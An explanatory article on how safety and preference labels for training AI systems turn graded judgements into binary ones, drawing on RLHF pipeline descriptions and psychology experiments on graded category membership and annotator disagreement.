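# Graded concepts and annotator disagreement in the human labels that train AI systems

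## What human labels record and how they train a model

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. First they train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Then they adjust the model to make its answers more useful and less harmful. This second stage requires labels, which are short judgements such as "this answer is unsafe" or "this answer is better than that one". Annotators, usually contractors or crowd workers, make these judgements, although language models now do much of the same work. The dominant method for the second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. Annotators rank possible answers by some criterion. Where several people have judged the same answer, the developer merges their judgements. The developer then trains a reward model, which scores any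 answer, and finally adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

A label is usually stored as if it were a plain fact, such as a 1 for an unsafe answer. But words like "unsafe" and "helpful" may express graded concepts, which apply to some things more than to others, with no sharp line between what they cover and what they don't. If so, some step in the pipeline turns a matter of degree into a yes or a no. That step could be the wording of the task, the forced choice between two options, the merging of votes, or the loss function, which is the measure of a model's error that training reduces.

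### Boundaries and rankings

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot how locksmiths open a lock without its key. Answer A explains how the pins inside the lock work, describes the technique in general terms and warns the user to practise only on their own locks. Answer B gives no technique and suggests calling a locksmith. Five annotators read both answers. When asked whether A is unsafe, three say yes and two say no. When asked which answer could do more harm, all five pick A. When asked which answer is better, four pick A and one picks B.

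An annotator who answers "Is A unsafe?" gives a safety label, a judgement about whether one item falls in a category, and needs a boundary to make it. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) write the usual set-up as one function per annotator, which maps any text to 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe), and describe collecting such labels as standard practice. An annotator who answers "Which is better?" gives a preference label, a judgement that one of two responses beats the other, and needs only to order them. The five annotators agree that A carries more risk than B but split on whether A is unsafe, perhaps because some draw the line below A and others above it. Disagreement about where a boundary lies therefore appears in safety labels but can be absent from comparisons made by the same people.

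Developers sometimes use category labels to filter preference data, even though that data needs only a ranking. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators choose the better of two responses and record which of them were safe. In 18% of the safety dataset only the preferred response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta left out every pair in which the preferred response was unsafe and the other was safe, because it believed people would also find safer responses better. If a majority vote decided what counts as unsafe, this rule would have excluded the lock example, where A was judged unsafe by three votes to two but preferred by four to one.

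### The wording of the task and the forced choice

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI pipeline that set the pattern for many later ones. About 40 contractors ranked responses and filled in a form about individual responses. They rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered every other question on the form yes or no, including whether the response gave harmful advice or contained violent content. Earlier in the project, the team had asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but it dropped that question because answering it took too much speculation about how someone would use the text. The team replaced it with narrower yes-or-no questions.

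By Coyne's account, Anthropic was less strict about wording that same year and mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Its comparison form recorded how strongly a worker preferred one response, but little of that information was used to train the reward model. According to a passage from Anthropic's paper quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the company kept a comparison only if the preference was stronger than the weakest option, left out ties, and treated all the remaining comparisons as binary and of equal weight. Meta kept more information about preference strength. Its annotators had to pick a winner and mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure".

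So a two-way choice can preserve information about degree, depending on whether the form collects it and what the developer does next.

### Merging the votes

Once five annotators have voted on answer A, the developer has to decide what to store. A majority label keeps only the most common vote, so A's 3–2 vote is stored as "unsafe", just as a 5–0 vote would be. A soft label keeps the share of annotators who chose each answer, here 0.6 unsafe and 0.4 safe. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies the theory of voting to AI development, finds that storing a single label is more common. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), a study of recordings that several listeners had judged for emotion, notes that a single label discards the minority answers and the size of the majority, and that ties have to be broken by a separate rule.

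Soft labels are imprecise when each item has few annotators. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a shared competition on learning from disagreement, defines them as the proportion of annotations for each label, and notes that an odd number of annotators can never produce an even split. With five annotators, a label's proportion can take only six values. Five votes also give only a rough estimate for a wider population. If three of the five annotators choose a label, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.95.

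Many preference datasets have no labels to merge, because only one person labels each comparison. InstructGPT did this for most comparisons because of cost. When Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. A second contractor would therefore have given the opposite label on roughly a quarter of comparisons, but a single stored label doesn't show which ones.

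### Fitting a safety classifier

A safety classifier returns a probability *p* that a text is unsafe. The usual loss for a label *y* is −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]. If the developer stores the majority label for answer A, *y* is 1 and the loss is lowest at *p* = 1. With the soft label, *y* is 0.6 and the loss is lowest at *p* = 0.6. The total loss is also lowest at *p* = 0.6 if the developer enters the five votes as separate training examples. The loss function can therefore use graded labels, and the crisp category comes from the majority vote.

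Fitting one item in isolation is a simplification, since a classifier learns from many texts at once and has to generalise. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is trained without the written safety policy and has to infer a boundary from the labelled examples alone.

That boundary can move for reasons unrelated to any annotator's opinion. Alibaba's Qwen team, in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), found that doubling the proportion of safe examples in the training data made the classifier more permissive, so that some borderline texts went from unsafe to safe. The team put the effect to use. It trained a strict and a loose classifier on different mixes, applied both to data that neither had seen, and marked the texts on which they conflicted as a third class, "controversial". (The report's description of which mix produced the strict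 classifier contradicts its earlier finding, so the direction of the effect is less certain than its existence.)

A user of Qwen3Guard can count controversial texts as unsafe (the strict setting) or as safe (the loose setting), and which setting scores better depends on the test set. The F1 score used here has a maximum of 100 and falls when the model misses unsafe texts or flags safe ones. On prompts from the Aegis test set, the largest model scored 91.4 with the strict setting and 76.0 with the loose one. On OpenAI's moderation test set, it scored 68.8 with the strict setting and 81.3 with the loose one. The simplest explanation is that the people who labelled the two sets had different thresholds for calling a text unsafe. They may also have followed policies with different priorities, and F1 scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

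### Fitting a reward model

Preference labels go into a different formula. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, names the Bradley-Terry model of 1952 as a simple and widely used choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer A about 73% of the time. The prediction is 50% when the scores are equal and about 95% when A scores 3 points higher.

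The formula depends only on the gap between two scores, so 102 and 101 give the same 73% as any other scores one point apart. It therefore has no zero point and no line between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Ouyang and colleagues had to add a zero by shifting all the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged 0. A score of 0 therefore marks typical human work and doesn't show where answers stop being harmless.

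To train the reward model, the developer minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. Four votes for A and one for B, entered separately, give the lowest loss at a score gap of log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, which reproduces the 80% share. If the developer first merges the five votes into "A is better", that share is discarded. The loss then keeps falling as the gap widens, and only the other comparisons and the limits of training limit the scores. The formula itself also assumes that one score per answer is enough for everybody, so the score averages over people who want different things.

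Meta changed the loss to use the recorded degree of preference. The team subtracted a margin from the gap between the two responses' scores, larger for "significantly better" than for "slightly better", so that clear wins had to produce wider gaps. It reported that this helped the helpfulness reward model, especially on clearly separated pairs. On Meta's safety test set, the finished safety reward model picked the annotators' choice in 94.3% of the "significantly better" pairs, 76.3% of the "better" pairs, 65.7% of the "slightly better" pairs and 55.3% of the pairs marked negligible or unsure. Guessing would give 50%. Near-ties were still stored with one response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected", but the reward model could hardly predict which was which. Meta's team attributed this partly to annotator subjectivity, and people also agreed with each other less on those pairs.

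### Training the language model against the score

In the last step, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A safety classifier can also supply the score, and the Qwen team used Qwen3Guard this way. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization.

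Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty, with strength set by a number β, from the score to keep the language model close to its earlier version. Suppose the model was at first equally likely to give A or B, and their scores are 2 and 1. Under the best trade-off between score and penalty, the odds of A over B are then e^(1/β) to 1. With β = 1, the model would give A 73% of the time, in line with the predicted preferences. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. A small β can turn a mild lean among annotators into a near-certainty in the chatbot's behaviour, even when the wording, the form, the merging and the loss have all preserved the split.

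### Who makes the labels in 2026

In 2022 and 2023, pipelines relied on people for most of their labels. Developers now often give a language model a written policy and have it do the labelling. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads the policy each time it is used, so a developer can move a boundary by editing the policy instead of retraining a classifier. The approach began with an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. OpenAI scores the models against a "golden set" of reference labels, and acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better.

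Anthropic's chatbot Claude uses its constitution, a long document about its intended values, to generate training data that include rankings of possible responses. People are still involved, and Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as tasks for crowd workers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes model-generated examples for safety and evaluation alongside data from OpenAI's staff, its vendors and experienced professionals, but doesn't give the proportions.

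Human judgement has partly moved to the start and end of the process, where people write the policy and check the result. For Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million training samples, the team filled in missing labels by a vote among several Qwen models and used a small human-labelled set as the reference.

Voting among models can produce labels as all-or-nothing as those from voting among people. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, five language models applied written rules to each item, and the developers kept only the items on which at least four models agreed. An item that split the models 3–2, as the lock answer split its annotators, would have been discarded. Human annotators later agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average, but that figure covers only items that passed the filter, so it cannot show how people would judge the discarded ones.

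### Four reasons for a split vote

The 3–2 vote on answer A could have several causes. One is a cut-off difference, where the annotators rank answers the same way but draw the line between safe and unsafe at different points. For example, all five may see A as moderately risky, but two of them still consider moderate risk safe.

Annotators may instead weigh different features, one looking at the technical detail and another at the warning about ownership. This criteria difference can change how they rank items as well as where they set the cutoff. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable.

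An annotator may also have no settled view and might label the same item differently a week later, which is called self-inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues cite 1964 public opinion research in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers.

The last possibility is that the annotator simply made a mistake. Oesterling and colleagues describe annotators who are supposed to judge only the chatbot's response but label the whole exchange, so an alarming question makes a harmless reply look unsafe.

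A majority vote treats all of these sources of disagreement the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this works only if each person holds a preference, the task captures it, and merging the labels recovers the true signal. They think these conditions are plausible where one response is clearly better than the other, but doubtful for questions about values. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training and quality control for mistakes, clearer wording for ambiguous policies, and, where people's values really differ, deliberation about whose view should count. They admit that ambiguity is often hard to separate from differences in values, since clarifying a policy can mean taking a side. They also report that language models disagree with one another as annotators, so replacing people with models does not remove the disagreement.

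Their scheme has no separate category for self-inconsistency. A developer can look for it by asking an annotator the same question twice, but this won't reveal differences in criteria. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answer both times and still disagree with colleagues who read the word another way.

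## Experiments on how people judge category membership

In the 1970s, psychologists began asking students questions such as whether an olive is a fruit or whether bookends are furniture. The students disagreed with each other, and some changed their answers when asked again. These experiments are the main laboratory evidence that everyday concepts are graded. Most of them concern plants, animals and household objects, so they are only indirect evidence about how people apply a word like "unsafe".

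### Definitions, prototypes and remembered cases

On the classical view, a concept is defined by a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. A bachelor is an unmarried man, so anyone who meets both conditions is fully a bachelor and anyone else is not one at all. Koriat and Sorka (2017) describe this as the dominant view until the 1970s and list several findings against it: researchers had trouble writing down defining attributes for natural concepts, membership seemed to come in degrees, and people sorted the same items inconsistently.

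The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues offered an alternative based on how features cluster. Creatures with feathers, for example, also tend to have wings and to fly. On the prototype view, a person's concept of a bird is a summary of such a cluster, and a creature counts as a bird if it resembles the summary closely enough. *Concepts as Prototypes*, by Hampton, names four observations that led researchers to apply this view to one field after another. Some cases are unclear because there is no rule to settle them, even when people know the relevant facts. Some members are better examples than others. People describe a concept by features that not every member has, and they usually can't state a rule for membership. Rosch warned in 1978 that such effects do not prove that people store prototypes, and she doubted that people do. The American Psychiatric Association adopted the same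 structure for concepts in its 1994 diagnostic manual, where a patient could qualify for a diagnosis by showing a set number of symptoms from a longer list.

*Concepts Don't Work That Way*, a blog post on philosophical method, quotes Gregory Murphy's 2002 textbook on two measurable effects of typicality. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a chicken is, and Rosch's typicality ratings for ten categories had a reliability of .97, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Individual raters may still have differed a good deal, because averages over a large group can be very stable despite such differences.

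Medin and Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people remember particular cases and compare each new item with them, rather than with a summary of the category. Robert Nosofsky developed this exemplar view into a mathematical model. *The generalized context model* (2012) describes the model in plain terms, saying that people store individual examples of a category in memory and classify a new object by its similarity to them.

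1. Distance: d(i, j) = [Σ w_m |x_im − x_jm|^r]^(1/r)
2. Similarity: s(i, j) = e^(−c · d(i, j))
3. Probability of answering "unsafe" = (summed similarity to remembered unsafe cases) / (summed similarity to all remembered cases)

Here x_im is the value of item i on dimension m, and w_m is the share of attention that the person gives to that dimension. The constant c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. When c = 1, each extra unit of distance cuts similarity to 37% of its previous value. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, r is 1 for dimensions that people can easily tell apart, which adds up the differences, and 2 for dimensions that people perceive as a blend, which gives ordinary straight-line distance.

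Two hypothetical annotators both rate answer A from the lock example 6 out of 10 for technical detail and 2 out of 10 for signs of bad intent. They give the two dimensions equal weight (½ each), r and c are both 1, and each remembers one unsafe case and one safe case.

| | Remembered unsafe case (detail, intent) | Remembered safe case (detail, intent) | Distance from A to unsafe case | Distance from A to safe case | Chance of answering "unsafe" |
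|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | (7, 3) | (3, 1) | 1 | 2 | 73% |
| Annotator 2 | (8, 4) | (5, 1) | 2 | 1 | 27% |

For annotator 1, the answer's similarity is e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 to the unsafe case and e^(−2) ≈ 0.14 to the safe one, so the unsafe case accounts for about 73% of the total similarity. The two annotators perceive the answer identically and differ only in the cases they have seen before.

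People with identical memories can also disagree if they attend to different features, which is a criteria difference. Suppose two more annotators both remember an unsafe case at (7, 8) and a safe case at (2, 2). One puts 90% of the weight on technical detail and has an 89% chance of calling answer A unsafe. The other puts 90% of the weight on intent and has a less than 1% chance of calling it unsafe.

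The model also allows the same person to answer inconsistently. If annotator 1 answered the question twice independently, the two answers would differ 2 × 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 39% of the time. Hampton notes that under exemplar models this inconsistency disappears only when people have learned the categories very well or the categories are very distinct.

Both the prototype view and the exemplar view predict borderline cases, so these cases do little to show which view is right. The answer could still matter in practice. If the exemplar view is right, new annotators would judge later items partly by comparing them with the samples a developer showed them, so different samples could change their judgments even under the same written instructions.

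### Asking the same people twice

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 Princeton students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first belonged to the category named by the second. The students answered the same questions again in a later session. A separate group of 24 rated how typical each item was of its category, so that rating typicality couldn't influence anyone's yes-or-no answers. The first group agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed with each other about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions.

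*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, by Verheyen, White and Égré, reports that 17% of all answers departed from the majority answer for the item, and that students changed 12% of their answers after about a month. Murphy reports that students changed 22% of their answers for intermediate items, but under 3% for the best examples and the clear non-members. He takes this as evidence of real uncertainty, because careless students would have changed their answers on the easy items too. Fairly high typicality did not guarantee agreement. One item in the published data had an average typicality rating of 8.04 on a scale that ran to 10, yet only 47% of students answered "yes".

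A split vote on a single item is harder to interpret. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, imagines a sample in which 60% say that chess is a sport. Every person might be undecided and say yes with a probability of 0.6, or 60% might firmly believe that chess is a sport and 40% firmly deny it. If asked again, undecided people would change their answer 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, as often as two different people would disagree, while people with firm beliefs would never change theirs.

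In the 1978 figures, some of the disagreement came from students who wavered and some from stable differences between students. If 17% of answers depart from the majority, two different students should disagree on somewhere between 17% and 29% of the questions, depending on how the minority answers are spread across the questions. Students who were asked twice changed their answers on only 12% of the questions. (Some may have remembered and repeated their first answer, in which case 12% understates the wavering.) Hampton draws the same conclusion and warns against treating a 60% yes vote as a degree of membership of 0.6. The soft label of 0.6 for answer A is ambiguous in the same way, because it could describe five undecided people or two groups that consistently disagree.

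Later work has reproduced the basic result. In *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories* (2006), Hampton, Dubois and Yeh examined whether people are vague about categories partly because experimenters give them no reason for sorting. They gave some participants a practical purpose, others a technical or quasi-legal one, and a control group none. According to Verheyen and colleagues, 19% of the answers in that study differed from the majority and 10% changed when participants answered again, close to the original rates.

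Verheyen and colleagues ran their own two-session study with 60 Belgian students and 132 pairs, most of them chosen to be borderline. Between sessions, the students changed 16% of their answers for ordinary categories such as fish and sports, and 19% for improvised categories such as "things you rescue from a burning house". This difference was not statistically reliable. At least one student changed their answer on all but eight of the pairs.

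### A cut-off on a scale of similarity

*Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) used the 1978 data to test what Hampton calls the threshold model, a simple account of how people turn a graded impression into a yes or a no. In this model, someone deciding whether a sewing machine is furniture calls to mind the features of furniture, judges how well a sewing machine matches them, and says yes if the match exceeds a cut-off. The features can include function, origin and parentage as well as appearance, and their weights depend on the person and the purpose.

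If the cut-off varies between people, or within one person from day to day, the share of yes answers should rise in an S-curve as items become more similar to the prototype. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, draws such a curve for "tall", with cut-offs centred on 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. With these values, 16% of people would call a 175 cm man "tall", 50% a 180 cm man and 84% a 185 cm man. If everyone used the same fixed cut-off, the curve would be a single step from 0 to 100%.

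Hampton used typicality ratings to stand in for similarity. That gave a clear prediction to test. If typicality and membership both depend on one scale of similarity, no item should be more typical of a category than another item and yet less likely to get a yes. The published data covered 492 items in 18 categories, because the original team had removed pairs whose categories merely overlapped. Hampton dropped one further category that had only ten items left, which gave 482 items in 17 categories. He also adjusted the typicality ratings to allow for differences in the make-up of the lists. The fitted curve was

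share of yes answers = Φ(−2.91 + 0.57 × typicality)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the mathematical form of the S-curve. Between typicality 5 and 6 the predicted share jumps from 48% to 70%. Between 9 and 10 it only creeps from 98.7% to 99.7%. An item's typicality can thus keep rising after practically everyone has already said yes.

Predicted and observed shares correlated at .927, so typicality alone accounted for about 86% of the variation. Part of this fit came from items that were easy to judge, such as a car as a candidate animal and a bee as a candidate bird. When Hampton kept only the 324 items with between 5% and 95% yes answers, the correlation was .85, which still accounts for about 72% of the variation. Among these borderline items, the correlation was .98 for birds but only .68 for fish and for animals.

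Thirty-six items were far off the curve, many for recognisable reasons. Whales, porpoises and seals look like fish, so people rated them as more typical of fish than their share of yes answers would suggest. Tomatoes and olives were rated as less typical of fruit than their share of yes answers would suggest. Orange juice got a high typicality rating as a fruit by association, although few people would call it one. Some animals, such as the single-celled euglena, were unfamiliar, which lowers typicality ratings without making people say no. Hampton had 20 more students judge the items on familiarity and technical membership, and their answers supported these explanations, including the difference between how a thing looks and what it is.

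A single scale of similarity with a movable cut-off is therefore a good first approximation, with systematic exceptions for items whose appearance doesn't match their underlying properties. Safety labels may well have similar exceptions. A chatbot answer full of alarming words but without any usable instructions could look like a typical unsafe answer, and careful annotators could still judge it safe.

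Hampton points out that his analysis is limited because it uses group totals. The same S-curve appears whether each person has a fixed cut-off in a different place or everyone's cut-off drifts around the same point. Telling these apart requires statistical models of each person's answers.

### Odd numbers, penguins and pizzas

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated Rosch's rating task with categories that have exact definitions, including "odd number", "even number" and "female", alongside fruit, vegetables, sports and vehicles. People gave graded ratings in every category, and they confirmed the membership of better examples faster whether or not the category had an exact definition. In a third experiment, new participants first said whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. They judged that "odd number" was well defined,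 but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

Graded ratings alone cannot show that a concept is graded. Armstrong and colleagues propose that people have both a core definition and a separate set of cues for recognising members quickly. White hair and home-baked cookies make someone a typical grandmother, but she is one only if a child of hers has a child. This weakens much of the early evidence from typicality ratings. It is less of a problem for McCloskey and Glucksberg's study, where students answered yes or no and still reversed some of their answers, which we would not expect if they were asked whether 34 is even.

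The same caution applies to AI data. When annotators spread their answers over a seven-point severity scale, they may be reporting how typical each text is of unsafe material. They could do that even if they all thought "unsafe" had a sharp definition.

Osherson and Smith (1997) concluded that typicality and membership depend on different mental processes, because a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, yet both are fully birds. They added that typicality has no upper limit, whereas degree of membership cannot exceed 1. A perfect red apple is a better example of "red apple" than of "apple", and a better example still of "round shiny red apple".

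Hampton replied that two measures can differ in range and still depend on the same quantity. In one of his examples, a teacher grades the same work both on a scale and as a simple pass or fail. In another, everyone agrees that the top two notes on a piano are both high and that one is higher than the other, and both judgements depend on pitch. On the threshold model, the robin and the penguin are both well past the cut-off, and the robin is further past it. The two birds therefore don't refute the model, although the 36 stray items suggest that one scale isn't enough for every concept.

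Kamp and Partee (1995) addressed a problem with fuzzy logic, which gives statements degrees of truth. In fuzzy logic, two statements joined by "and" are together only as true as the less true one. If "A is unsafe" is true to degree 0.5, then "A is unsafe and A is not unsafe" is also true to degree 0.5, which is odd because it is a contradiction. They instead considered every permissible boundary for a category. The contradiction is false wherever the boundary falls, and an item's degree of membership is the share of permissible boundaries that put it inside the category. If the boundary for "tall" can fall anywhere between 170 and 180 cm, a man of 172 cm is tall to degree 0.2.

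This works for height because we can rank people in centimetres. Hampton objects that no comparable measure ranks tomatoes, avocados, pumpkins and olives as fruit, unless it is similarity, which Kamp and Partee wanted to do without. He cites two results that show how much such a measure matters. When people judged pairs of colours on the border between blue and purple, they contradicted the order of the colours only 8 times in nearly 6,000 trials. In an unpublished study of categories without a single dimension, a person's verdict on one borderline item was effectively independent of their verdict on another shown at the same time. If harm is like colour, annotators would share a ranking and differ only in their cut-offs, but if it is like fruit, they might not share a ranking at all.

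Lance Rips directly challenged the link between similarity and category membership. In a 1989 study, he asked people to imagine a round object halfway in size between a large American quarter and a small pizza. Across a set of such pairs, 63% chose the category with the more variable size (here, the pizza) when asked what the object was, but 69% found it more similar to the other one. Hampton answers that being a quarter may require more similarity than being a pizza, and adds that other researchers reproduced the difference between the two judgments only when participants thought aloud. Another of Rips's studies, which is harder to dismiss, described a bird-like creature that chemicals had turned into something like an insect. People found it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. Hampton criticises the design and wants a replication, but accepts that the normal relation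 between similarity and membership may not hold in imaginary cases of this kind.

His own experiments suggest that hidden facts don't always determine how people categorize something. He described to participants an animal whose parents were both zebras but which, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of them said it was really a zebra.

### Whether a hard question has a right answer

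A person can waver over a question and still believe it has a right answer. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has argued that vague words have precise boundaries, but that we don't know where they lie. Hampton compares this to asking people to rank rivers by length. They would disagree with each other and change their minds, although every river has a length. Disagreement and self-inconsistency can't rule out Williamson's view, because it predicts both. Égré calls the view controversial, since it implies that there is a fact about whether someone of middling height is tall.

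*A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories* (Kalish, 1992) tested whether people treat category membership as a matter of degree. Nineteen students rated each item twice, once for typicality and once for membership. Both scales had an absolute answer at each end ("not at all a bird", "completely a bird") and seven graded steps between them. For the category "female", about 80% of the membership ratings were absolute but only 46% of the typicality ratings were, so the students treated the two questions differently. Animals and artifacts drew significantly more graded membership ratings than "female" did. Among birds, 40% of students gave the penguin a graded rating and fewer than 10% gave one to the hummingbird. Kalish could not rule out that typicality had influenced the membership ratings.

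A second study used a two-way choice instead of ratings. Twenty other students read about pairs of people who disagreed over a strange object or animal. For instance, John says it is a lizard and Jane says it isn't. The students decided whether one of the two had to be wrong or whether people could legitimately disagree. They accepted disagreement about animals and artifacts significantly more often than disagreement about well-defined categories such as "even number". But only 42% accepted it for "lizard" and 20% for "dog".

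In pilot work, many of those who did accept it explained that John and Jane might be using different criteria, such as appearance for one and biology for the other. Each set of criteria could give a definite answer, and the category would look graded only because people hadn't settled which set to use. A safety vote could split in the same way if each annotator applied a precise but slightly different definition of "unsafe".

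Hard cases may also differ by subject matter. Malt suggests that hard cases among artifacts arise because the categories have no clear boundary, as when people try to decide whether a television is furniture or an electrical appliance. Concepts of natural kinds, such as animals, seem to have something closer to a core. A developer who treats annotators' dissent as error is assuming that "unsafe" is like a natural kind, with an underlying fact that the majority is more likely to have found. But "unsafe" is more like "furniture" if people created the category for a purpose and never fixed its boundaries.

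### "Lie", "offensive" and "harmful"

Few of the classic experiments used words that pass judgement on someone. The best-known exception is Coleman and Kay's (1981) study of the verb "lie". They proposed that a prototypical lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight stories, one for each combination of elements present and absent, and asked people to what extent the character in each story had lied. hellog's *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016), an entry in a Japanese blog on the history of English, quotes their conclusions at length.

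The story with all three elements received by far the highest score, and the story with none received by far the lowest. In 19 of the possible pairs of stories, one story contained every element of the other plus at least one more. Most people gave the fuller story the higher score in all 19 pairs, and 18 of these results were significant at the .01 level. Comparisons between stories that differed in two elements showed that the speaker's belief mattered most, followed by the intention to deceive and then actual falsity.

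That order makes a chatbot's honesty harder to label. Annotators can often check whether a statement is false, but it is much harder to establish the two elements that counted most, whether the chatbot believes what it writes and whether it intends to deceive. Annotators who agree on what a lie is could still give the same false sentence different honesty labels because they make different assumptions about the chatbot's beliefs.

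Critics of the study have argued that Coleman and Kay defined the prototype wrongly even for clear cases, and that some of the middling scores came from imprecise stories. The objection from "odd number" also applies, because participants were rating an extent and so may have reported how good an example of a lie each story was. Yes-or-no answers can look much more clear-cut. In one later experiment, nearly 80% of participants called a true statement a lie when the speaker's motive was dishonest, and only 10% called a false statement a lie when the motive was honest. Other results conflict with the finding on true statements, and suggest that a speaker who says something true while believing it false only *thinks* they have lied. The evidence that ratings of "lie" are graded is therefore better than the evidence that membership is graded.

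It is also uncertain whether the pattern is universal. Adha observes that definitions of lying come mainly from Western philosophers and that many of the experiments took place in Western language communities. Adha has reused the eight-story method to test whether people elsewhere judge lies the same way.

Kalish's study included "offensive" only as one of the control words that he assumed to be graded, along with "red", "tall", "friendly" and "funny". Students largely accepted disagreement about these words, but Kalish reported them as a group, so we can't tell from his results how many students would have accepted disagreement about whether something is offensive. People might accept two views of "tall" much more readily than two views of a racial insult. Verheyen and colleagues describe disagreement over vague categories as faultless, meaning that neither side has made a mistake. This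 is easy to accept when the question is whether hiking is a sport. When the question is whether a text endangers somebody, it is a substantive moral claim that experiments on sports and fruit can't support.

"Harmful" also differs in structure from "fruit", whose best examples are close to the average fruit. Hampton treats "bully" and "violent" as words with an ideal at the far end of a scale, so their best examples are extreme, and both typicality and membership depend on how far along the scale something is. Whether such a word applies also depends heavily on what the thing is compared with, since a violent hamster may be less violent than a friendly pit bull. An annotator who calls an answer harmful has to choose a comparison, perhaps other chatbot answers or what a search engine would return, and annotators who choose differently will disagree even if they see the same amount of risk.

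Annotators may also consider the consequences of a mistake, whereas nothing bad happens if a student wrongly calls an olive a fruit. An annotator who thinks a text is probably fine may still label it unsafe, because missing a dangerous text seems worse than flagging a harmless one. Égré makes a related point about machine classifiers, whose cut-off depends partly on how bad each kind of error is. The word-pair experiments did not vary the consequences of a mistake, so they cannot be used to estimate how much those consequences would shift annotators' cut-offs.

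An authority can also settle a borderline case by adopting a rule. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted new criteria for "planet", which reduced the number of recognized planets in the solar system from nine to eight. AI developers do something similar when they write a safety policy. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students had no such document, so we can infer little from their rates of disagreement about how often annotators with a policy would disagree.

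## Separating different cut-offs from different criteria

Researchers can't tell from a vote share whether the people who disagree rank the items in the same order. They need each person's labels for many items. Suppose several annotators label the same ten chatbot answers, ordered from least to most harmful. If the annotators share that ranking, each one's labels form a run of "safe" followed by a run of "unsafe", and only the switching point differs. An annotator who calls the fourth answer unsafe and the seventh safe breaks the pattern. One break may be a mistake, but if many annotators break the pattern in the same places, they are probably ranking the answers by a different criterion.

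Steven Verheyen, Gert Storms and their colleagues applied two statistical models that build on this idea. The Rasch model lets people differ only in their cut-offs, and a later mixture model also lets them differ in their criteria.

### One ranking, many cut-offs

The Rasch model comes from educational testing, where it estimates both the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions from right and wrong answers. Verheyen, Hampton and Storms (2010), in *A probabilistic threshold model*, used it to turn Hampton's threshold model into a formula for individual answers:

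P(person c says item i belongs) = σ(α(β_i − θ_c))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that converts score gaps into probabilities in a reward model. β_i is the position of item i on the scale, or how well it fits the category, and θ_c is person c's cut-off on that scale. The positive number α sets how steeply the probability rises as an item passes the cut-off. If α is 1 and an answer has position 1 on a scale of harm, an annotator with a cut-off of 0 calls it unsafe 73% of the time, and one with a cut-off of 2 does so 27% of the time.

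The fitting procedure estimates positions and cut-offs together. Items that many people accept get high positions, and people who accept many items get low cut-offs. The data came from 250 psychology students in Leuven, who gave yes-or-no answers about 24 items for each of eight categories: fruits, vegetables, fish, insects, furniture, tools, sciences and sports. Another 40 students rated how typical the items were. The estimated positions correlated with those ratings at .94 to .98, although the fitting had not used them. Hampton had found a similar link in group totals, and this result extends it to a model of individual answers.

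People's cut-offs did differ. When Verheyen and colleagues gave everyone the same cut-off in the model, it predicted that people would contradict themselves as often as they disagreed with the majority, but McCloskey and Glucksberg had found that people contradicted themselves less often. A person's strictness in one category only weakly predicted their strictness in another. The highest correlation between people's cut-offs in two categories was .34, for furniture and tools. If the same is true of safety labels, a developer can't measure how strict an annotator is about violent text and assume they are equally strict about medical advice.

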